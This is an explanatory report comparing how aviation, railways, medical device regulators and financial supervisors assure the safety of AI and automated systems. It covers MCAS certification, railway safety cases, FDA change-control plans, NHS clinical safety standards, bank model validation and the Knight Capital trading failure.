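Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within about four seconds. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without the other effects of a failed sensor. The pilots who crashed also faced a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a company pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and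 had called the result catastrophic.

Under the rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Boeing later raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the lower rating.

The FAA did not catch the mistake, partly because it had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees. By late 2016 it had handed over 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. FAA engineers did not fully understand the more powerful version of MCAS, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. Delegation is common in aviation because manufacturers employ far more specialists than regulators do, but here it meant that Boeing employees checked a safety assessment on which Boeing's schedule depended.

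The aircraft was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and activates only once per event.

A developer who plans to rely on a pilot, doctor or driver should therefore provide evidence that the person can respond in time. Collins can reasonably assume that a pilot has time to reject a bad cruising altitude. The same assumption would need thorough testing for a network that advises pilots during landing.

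### How railways use safety cases

European railways already require a safety case as a single document, while aviation mostly spreads this kind of material across many separate reports. EN 50129, the standard for signalling systems, divides the safety case into six parts: a description of the system, a quality report, a safety management report, a technical report, links to related safety cases and a conclusion.

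A supplier can write one safety case for a product, a second for a typical use and a third for a particular site. A device that detects trains might have a general safety case that hundreds of level crossings share. Each crossing then needs its own argument only for local matters, such as the road layout. An assessor who had no part in the design examines the work.

European rules give a company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. The second option is a version of the "at least as safe" rule. The existing system must have a good record, still qualify for approval today, and have functions and operating conditions similar to those of the new system.

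The reference system for an obstacle-detection camera is a driver watching the track. Accident records show what trains hit, but rarely how far away the driver first saw it or how often drivers missed something that moved off the track in time. A supplier would have to measure drivers' performance before claiming that its camera matches it.

The railway standards also give little guidance on machine learning. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) found no safety standard for developing machine learning systems. A newer railway standard, EN 50716, discusses the difficulties only in general terms in an annex, according to Zeller and Schnitzer's *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025).

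### A safety case for a driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn tried to fill that gap. Its team wrote an example safety case for a regional train that uses AI to detect obstacles, and had the safety case assessed. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß's *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from the train maker Siemens Mobility.

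The team started from a list of problems specific to AI, such as wrong labels in the training data, and for each one wrote requirements that a test or review could check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to a network that marks which parts of a camera image show the track. For a regional train, for example, "lack of robustness" has to become a requirement about fog and heavy rain, which a vehicle inside a factory would not need. Experts often had to choose the pass marks by judgement, because nobody knew how much a given drop in a test score would endanger the train.

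The team found usable methods for many of the problems, including bad labels and overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. But Zeller and Schnitzer report that they could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones, or that the network was reliable in unusual situations. The project did not address how to measure the network's uncertainty. These are serious gaps. Developers need synthetic images most for situations where a mistake could kill someone, such as when people or cars are on the tracks, because real footage of them is scarce.

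Both authors work for Siemens, so their admission of unsolved problems is more credible than the successes they report. The example safety case is mainly useful for showing future assessors where to look first.

### Limiting what the network has to do

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, made the task easier by restricting the operational design domain. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railways' digital programme, the trains travel without passengers between the depot and their first or last station, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. A European signalling system supervises the whole movement and keeps trains apart, so the obstacle detector does not have to prevent collisions between trains.

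The speed limit greatly reduces how far ahead the detector must look. A train that slows by one metre per second every second needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, but about 990 metres, sixteen times as far, from 160. There are no passengers on board, but a mistake could still injure people on the track.

In 2026 a Siemens train prepared itself and drove from the depot to its starting station, detecting obstacles on the way. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a separate safety platform that controls braking and brings the train to a safe state if something malfunctions. The demonstration shows that the trip is technically possible, but approval would also require evidence of how often the detector misses an obstacle. The safety platform may not respond to such a miss, because a camera can be working normally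 when the system fails to detect a person.

Monitors that check a network's output have a similar weakness. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes the KI-LOK project, which combined a learned perception system with a conventional program that checks its results while the train is running. The project also used a mathematical model of the steering system to test whether perception errors could lead to unsafe movements. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), which covers the same kind of checker, explains that the checker can confirm a sign the network has reported, but other measures are needed for signs the network overlooks. For example, the checker might reject a false "proceed" signal, but it has nothing to check if the network never reports a "stop" signal.

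The FAA asks why a designer who has a backup that guarantees safety would not use it all the time. For trains, the reason is often that the backup just stops the train, which is safe but leaves it unable to carry anyone anywhere. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly and land it.

### What suits products that change faster

Makers of hospital or banking software could adopt several of these practices now. They could rate the severity of each failure before deciding how much testing to do, have someone outside the project check the rating, and test whether users respond as the rating assumes. The railways' separate safety cases for product, use and site would also suit a diagnostic program that many hospitals buy, because each hospital could reuse the general argument and focus on its own workflow.

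The one-in-a-billion target is a poor model for AI developers. Aircraft engineers reach it by combining independent parts whose failure rates they know, but few AI developers have independent parts or known failure rates.

Slow standard-setting is also a problem. The joint aviation committee began work in 2019 and still has only a draft, which doesn't cover the most critical uses. Aircraft makers can wait because their designs stay in service for decades, but a software company would replace its product many times in seven years.

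Updating a model is the hardest practice to transfer. The FAA expects a new safety assessment for every version of a learned model, which limits how often a company can change it. If each assessment took six weeks and the company ran them one at a time, it could release about eight versions a year. The safe.trAIn team automated much of its testing to shorten the assessment cycle, but experts still had to interpret some of the results.

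## Getting approval for medical AI

The FAA expects a new assessment for every version of a learned model, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree some updates with it in advance. A maker has to get the original product authorised before it can use that option. Some medical software needs no authorisation.

### When software counts as a device

Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

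- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not advise patients directly.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA normally treats software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options as failing the third condition. In January 2026 it announced that it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions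 that were not in the law.

The FDA's paired examples show where it now draws the line.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
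| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Finds the abnormality in the image itself |

The 24-hour prediction counts as a device because a doctor using it has little time to check the software's reasoning. For the other products, the FDA relies on doctors to check the reasoning themselves. It asks makers to describe their data and test results in plain language, but it does not review those descriptions before sale. A hospital that buys an antibiotic adviser therefore can't assume that any regulator has examined it.

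### Three routes to the American market

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as that one |
| De Novo | Nothing similar exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, are enough to make it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high, as with an implanted defibrillator | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, usually from clinical trials |

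The FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, and well over 90% came through the 510(k) route. For a program that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images. Sometimes the maker also runs a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the program.

The evidence in De Novo applications can vary widely. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that alerts specialists to possible strokes, based partly on a test with 300 stored scans. The same year it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, where it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. The stronger evidence was appropriate because no specialist would check IDx-DR's result for mistakes.

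A De Novo device can serve as the comparison for later 510(k) applications. Makers of other stroke programs could compare their products with the 2018 one instead of going through De Novo review themselves. This saves time, but accuracy could gradually fall across successive devices, as it can in a series of non-inferiority trials.

### How strong is the clinical evidence?

Critics argue that many of these devices reach patients with little clinical evidence. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found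 none for 226, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

Public summaries leave out much of what the FDA's reviewers see, as defenders point out, but hospitals have to choose products without seeing the confidential file. Defenders also point out that stored scans can fairly test a narrow task, such as flagging a bleed. But tests on stored scans are a less reliable guide to how the program will perform on future patients, as the Toronto silent trial showed, and they cannot show whether patients recover better.

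Another reply is that trials take too long for software. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial began enrolling in April 2021, but its main result, on cancers that appear between screenings, was not published until January 2026. The trial shows that large studies of AI are possible, but few makers would keep a program unchanged for nearly five years.

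Data on recalls give the critics some support. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of these 60 devices had no reported clinical validation. This does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, because a recall can be for a minor software fault that no trial would detect.

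A sensible compromise would be to require prospective studies when a program replaces a doctor's judgement or a missed diagnosis could kill someone, and to accept stored data from several hospitals for lower-risk aids. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, so makers now have less official advice on the subject.

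### A change plan for an intensive care alarm

Once a device is on the market, its maker normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes that requirement for changes the FDA has already reviewed. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three routes.

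A PCCP lists the planned changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so the ones below are invented.

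Suppose the plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms and allows the detection rate to fall by at most two percentage points. The maker runs both versions on recordings of 1,000 unstable episodes. The original catches 900 and the new version 896, because the new version misses 27 that the original caught and catches 23 that the original missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.8 points worse to 1.0 point better, so even its worst end is within the two-point limit. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without another application.

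In the FDA's example, the maker compares the new version with the original device, not with the previous update. This prevents small losses from accumulating over updates. But if the FDA later clears an updated version through a new 510(k), other makers can use that version as their comparison.

A change can fall outside the plan because the maker does something new or because it tests a planned change in a different way.

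| Device | What the maker does | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retrains it and meets the targets in the plan | No |
| Intensive care alarm | Claims that it now predicts instability before it starts | Yes |
| Skin lesion program | Adds smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | No |
| Skin lesion program | Adds a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention | Yes |
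| Skin lesion program | Offers a version directly to patients | Yes |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrains it as planned, but judges the results against a different reference standard | Yes |

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA may seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale. But the maker decides whether an update has passed, and the FDA does not check the results before release, so a worse version could pass by chance. If a maker tries 20 retrained versions, each exactly two points worse than the original, each has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data for each.

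The guidance also covers programs that update themselves and updates that apply only at certain hospitals. If two hospitals have different versions of a program, good results at one are weaker evidence that the program works well at the other.

### Unfinished guidance on generative AI

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers applications and management after sale, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing this guidance a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which produces new text or images. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

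In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices. The agency stresses on its introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. One idea in the paper is to evaluate a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The comparison is limited because an examiner who asks a doctor 200 questions can assume a background of training and common sense that a language model may lack.

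The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could be reasonable for a program with low-risk, reversible effects. But FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed the evidence requirements before it had those powers, patients would bear the extra risk without the promised protection. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

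### The FDA's experiment with infusion pumps

The FDA has asked makers of one kind of device, the infusion pump, for a structured safety argument. These pumps deliver fluids such as painkillers and nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, including injuries and deaths, and makers carried out 87 recalls. Some faults were in the software. On some pumps, one press of a key could register as two, so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 might get 100.

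The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design. In 2010 it published draft guidance that asked for an assurance case in each 510(k) application, and it issued the final version in 2014. A manufacturer has to argue that its pump is safe for the intended use and link each hazard to a control and to evidence that the control works. For the repeated key press, the evidence might be tests of the keypad after years of wear and a study of whether nurses notice a wrong rate on the screen.

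Nobody appears to have published a study showing whether the requirement made pumps safer. Most of the assurance cases are confidential, and counts of problem reports depend on how many pumps are in use and how willing hospitals are to report. Serious recalls continued. A 2020 recall of Alaris pumps for software and system errors involved 55 reported injuries and one death. But hospitals keep pumps for many years, and the Alaris design was older than the guidance, so its failures are weak evidence about the value of assurance cases. The FDA has not extended the request to AI devices in general.

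### England's two safety cases for one system

The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires separate safety work from the maker of a health IT system, under the standard DCB0129, and from the hospital or other organisation that uses it, under DCB0160. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains how the two standards work together.

Suppose a hospital buys a prescribing system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Under DCB0129, the maker keeps a hazard log. One entry might cover a missed warning, with its cause (an out-of-date drug list), its possible effect (internal bleeding), the controls and the risk that remains after them. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, reviews the work. The maker then writes a clinical safety case report, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

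The maker may depend on the hospital for some controls, such as installing each new drug list, and has to tell the hospital about them in its report. Under DCB0160, the hospital appoints its own clinical safety officer and analyses its own hazards. The hospital might find problems that the maker could not discover from its own tests, such as night-shift doctors dismissing every warning because there are too many.

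Makers of medical devices usually also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. ISO 14971 covers harm to patients, users and others, while the DCB standards cover only harm to patients. It requires suitable clinical expertise but not a clinical safety officer. The most useful difference for a hospital is that DCB0129 requires the maker to share its safety case report, while ISO 14971 requires it to disclose residual risks but lets it keep its risk file private.

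The standards apply to a diagnostic AI program that is part of a health IT system, but not to one that works separately, even inside an NHS hospital. A program that analyses skin photographs on its own tablet could therefore be exempt until the hospital connects it to patients' records, although a wrong diagnosis would be just as harmful either way.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, adds that the standards assume software with predictable logic and don't explain how to document drift or a model's reasoning. Gigiu proposes adding the results of explanation tools, which estimate how much each input influenced a prediction, to the existing hazard logs and safety cases. Such a tool could reveal that a sepsis program relies heavily on the patient's ward, but not whether its predictions are accurate. Gigiu illustrates the proposal only with a simulated system.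 NHS England has been reviewing both standards, but in August 2026 the NHS advice service was still advising people to follow the existing ones.

### Device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess any device in Class IIa or above. The maker submits technical documents, a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

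The antibiotic adviser that the FDA would not regulate would probably need this outside assessment in Europe, because it recommends treatment for a particular patient. If so, it would also count as high-risk under the AI Act.

The AI Act allows updates that the maker specified in advance, but the device regulation has no formal equivalent of the PCCP, so the maker may still have to ask its notified body about a significant change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the AI Act's Section B, with cars and aircraft. This would reduce duplication but also remove most of the Act's direct requirements for devices until device law included its own.

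### What Britain's AI Airlock found

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, has used a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its rules fail for AI. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the seven products the MHRA chose from 51 applications.

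| Product | What it does | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from medical consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| Nu and Aegis | Support and monitor people who are losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How should the NHS monitor and update it? |
| Eye2Gene | Helps to identify genetic eye diseases | How can a maker monitor accuracy with few patients? |
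| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How can a maker find and correct worse results on some skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides from bowel cancer | Which measures suit a test with no perfect comparison? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | What if the program finds more than pathologists do? |

Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went beyond simulation workshops, so much of the report consists of expert opinion about hypothetical situations.

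TORTUS provided the clearest measurements. About 39% of real consultation notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose, such as a diagnosis nobody had made, when safeguards were not active, and 20% did when they were. One safeguard removed invented content and worked in both laboratory tests and real use. Another, designed to prevent manipulation of the system, worked in the laboratory but had no significant effect in real use because doctors were not trying to manipulate it. The first safeguard therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement. The MHRA does not say how many of the remaining 20% of notes could have harmed a patient.

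TORTUS had a precision of 98.9% in real use. Participants warned that such reliability could make doctors complacent, and suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit it. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous, since few edits could mean either that the doctor is complacent or that the note is correct.

If the reference used to judge a medical AI system is imperfect, the maker could be penalised for the system's correct findings. Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. If the pathologists' count were the reference, all the extra detections would count as false alarms, and at most 100 of every 132 detections would count as correct.

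The Airlock also found that the type of technical change does not determine how risky an update is. DeepX considered reducing the number of results that a doctor has to confirm, which would remove a protection without changing the model. PANProfiler's maker improved its model without changing the model's purpose or risk class, and could not tell from the current guidance whether the update counted as significant.

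The MHRA's 31 recommendations are for the agency itself, manufacturers and the approved bodies that assess devices. The agency should explain which changes a PCCP can include, how manufacturers can show that human oversight works, and which measures suit AI tests of tissue and blood. Manufacturers should check regularly that a product still does only what they said it would. They should also choose performance limits that matter to patients, since a large study can detect a change too small to affect anyone's care.

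An independent evaluation of the programme by Woodnewton, a research agency, found that participants valued the open discussions but wanted them to lead to clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months. The third phase is funded at £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026).

Draft British regulations published in 2026 would introduce PCCPs, but only for devices that an approved body oversees. That would exclude Class I, the lowest-risk class, whose makers can register a product without anyone checking its stated purpose. Experts who advised the Airlock suggested publishing these statements of purpose, which would let hospitals compare them with what the software does.

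## Meeting the rules for AI in banks and markets

Unlike many makers of medical AI, a bank can usually start using a new credit model without outside approval, because financial supervisors mostly oversee the firm rather than approve each model. The main exception is a model that calculates how much capital the bank must hold, which needs the supervisor's permission. For other models, the nearest equivalent to a safety case is the validation file, the bank's own record of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and what independent reviewers concluded.

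### What goes into a validation file

American regulators set the pattern for these files in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied similar principles since May 2024 through its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23.

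A bank starts with an inventory that lists each model's purpose, known limitations and latest review findings. The inventory can reveal dependencies between models. If the models for mortgages, loan losses and stress tests all use the same house-price forecast, a bad forecast will make all three wrong.

The bank then sorts the models by how much depends on them. American regulators call this materiality and base it on the model's purpose and the amount of business it affects. The PRA also wants banks to rate each model's complexity. A model that sets limits on $10 billion of credit card lending would be in the top tier, while one that predicts how many people will phone a branch might need only an inventory entry and an occasional check.

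The developers have to justify their data and method, and test the model on cases that were not used to train it, preferably from a later period. The PRA also expects tests under plausible changes in the economy, because a model trained on loans from years of low unemployment may fail in a recession.

Validators who did not build the model then examine its design and compare its predictions with what happened. American regulators call good criticism of this kind "effective challenge". Validators need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get things changed and to delay the launch if they find a serious flaw.

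The PRA expects validators and developers to have separate reporting lines. The American regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on who reports to whom. The PRA's approach seems safer, because Boeing's review of its own 737 MAX showed that expert reviewers also need to be independent.

### Generative AI and the American guidance

The American guidance has limited force. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the bank decide how often. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national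 banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

A flexible approach saves small banks from writing long reports on simple models. Flexibility also makes it harder for a validator to delay a profitable product, because the product's managers can reply that no regulator requires the extra work.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has federal model guidance for a traditional scorecard but not for a language model that reads loan applications. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk-management expectations still apply to generative and agentic AI.

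In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" following an executive order (OCC, 2026). The OCC suggests basing controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework mentions approval at important points in a system's life, but it creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

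In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Banks are therefore likely to face more questions about AI even though the federal guidance is voluntary.

SS1/23 defines a model more broadly, to include methods with qualitative inputs and outputs. A language model that summarises a borrower's finances for a loan officer would normally fall within this definition. But SS1/23 applies only to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own capital models. These firms assess themselves against it every year and report to their boards, but the PRA sees the results only if it asks. The PRA met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss how to apply SS1/23's principles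 to AI (PRA, 2025).

### A credit-scoring model on its way to approval

Suppose an American bank wants to replace the model that decides who gets a personal loan. The bank calls the current model the champion and the proposed one the challenger. For three months it runs both on the same 100,000 applications but acts only on the champion's decisions. Each model approves 60,000 people.

The bank can compare approval rates across groups before anyone has had time to repay or default. Its validators have decided in advance to reject any model that approves the smaller of two groups at less than 80% of the larger group's rate. This threshold comes from American employment practice, and many lenders use it as a warning sign.

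| | Champion | First challenger | Revised challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in the larger group (75,000 applicants) | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Approved in the smaller group (25,000 applicants) | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| Smaller group's rate as a share of the larger group's | 87% | 75% | 81% |

The first challenger fails the 80% test. Its developers find that it relies heavily on how long applicants have lived at their address, so they remove that input. The revised version passes but still approves 750 fewer people in the smaller group than the champion does. The validators should therefore ask whether another version could predict defaults just as well with a smaller gap.

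American lenders mostly cannot ask about race on applications for personal loans, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes comparisons of lending outcomes by race less precise. Federal interest in these comparisons has also declined. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for neutral lending policies with unequal effects, although deliberate discrimination remains illegal. States can still act, and that same month Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included unfair results from its underwriting model.

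The next test is whether the revised challenger picks better borrowers. The two models agree on 54,000 approvals, and each approves 6,000 people whom the other would refuse. A year later, the bank knows how the champion's borrowers have done:

| Applicants | Number | Defaults after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 54,000 | 1,890 (3.5%) |
| Approved only by the champion | 6,000 | 510 (8.5%) |
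| Approved only by the challenger | 6,000 | Unknown, because the bank refused them |

The second group defaulted more than twice as often as the first, which supports the challenger model's result in rejecting them. But the 6,000 applicants it selected instead might have defaulted even more often. Shadow mode cannot show whether they would have, because the bank never lent to them.

The bank could find out by lending to a random 600 of them during the trial. Suppose 36 default, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 8%, which is below the 8.5% default rate of the people the challenger would replace. If the other 5,400 default at the same rate, switching models would reduce defaults from 2,400 to 2,250 for the same number of loans.

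A small test also limits the cost of being wrong. If a fifth of the 600 had defaulted and each default cost $5,000, the bank would have lost $600,000. The same default rate among all 6,000 would have cost $6 million.

American law also requires the bank to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons. Developers of machine-learning models often use explanation tools to find these reasons, and validators can check whether the explanations are true. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 7%, and an applicant scores 9%. The tool identifies high credit card balances as the main reason. The validators change the balances in the applicant's data to a normal level and run the model again. If the prediction falls to 6%, the explanation is useful. If it falls only to 8.9%, the applicant could pay down the cards and still be refused.

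A committee inside the bank then decides whether to use the challenger model. It might approve the model for loans of up to $15,000 and require the bank to return to the champion if defaults exceed the forecast by a stated amount. The validation file should record these conditions and any objections that the committee overruled.

### Limits on trading algorithms

Mistakes in a credit model take months to appear, but a trading algorithm can lose large sums before anyone can respond. Regulators therefore require automatic limits on algorithmic trading.

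The European Union's main rules are in a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6. An investment firm has to test an algorithm away from the live market and confirm that it works properly with the exchange's systems. A designated senior person must authorise its release. Before release, the firm also has to set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments, such as shares, that the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
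- the size of the positions it builds up;
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders.

A firm might begin with five companies' shares on one exchange, orders of at most €20,000 and total holdings of at most €200,000. If those holdings lost 10% of their value before anyone reacted, the firm would lose at most €20,000. RTS 6 requires a cautious start, but it leaves the figures to the firm and does not state what evidence would justify raising them.

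Other controls remain after launch. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must shut off until a person restarts it. Every year the firm reviews its algorithms and controls and writes a validation report.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block an order from reaching the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The rule has few requirements for testing algorithms, but the checks are valuable because they can stop a bad order whatever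 caused it.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The company lost more than $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

The SEC traced the failure to an update of the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's developers reused a software flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If activated, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's request was complete.

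Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake because no live orders used the flag until the exchange's new programme started on 1 August. That day, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 error emails that mentioned Power Peg. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading went wrong, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

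The system was processing 212 customer orders, but it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

A second technician could have found the missing installation, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have been the better protection, because it would have worked even if nobody found the mistake. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

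The market access rule already required such controls. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

### Live testing in Britain and proposed guidelines in Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, now helps some of them test AI in real use. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each for its AI Live Testing scheme. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI*. Early projects included tools that give financial advice, speed up complaints or help people deal with debts. The firms receive advice from FCA specialists and technical help from Advai, a company that tests AI.

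QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that a second group, which includes those three banks, began testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year. An FCA official quoted in the article wants to help firms escape "perpetual pilots", projects that never reach ordinary customers. The aim is reasonable, but a regulator that wants more launches also has to be willing to tell a firm to stop. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the scheme prevents harm.

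The FCA has used the tests to advise other firms. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn partly from the scheme. The collection is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for agentic AI addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

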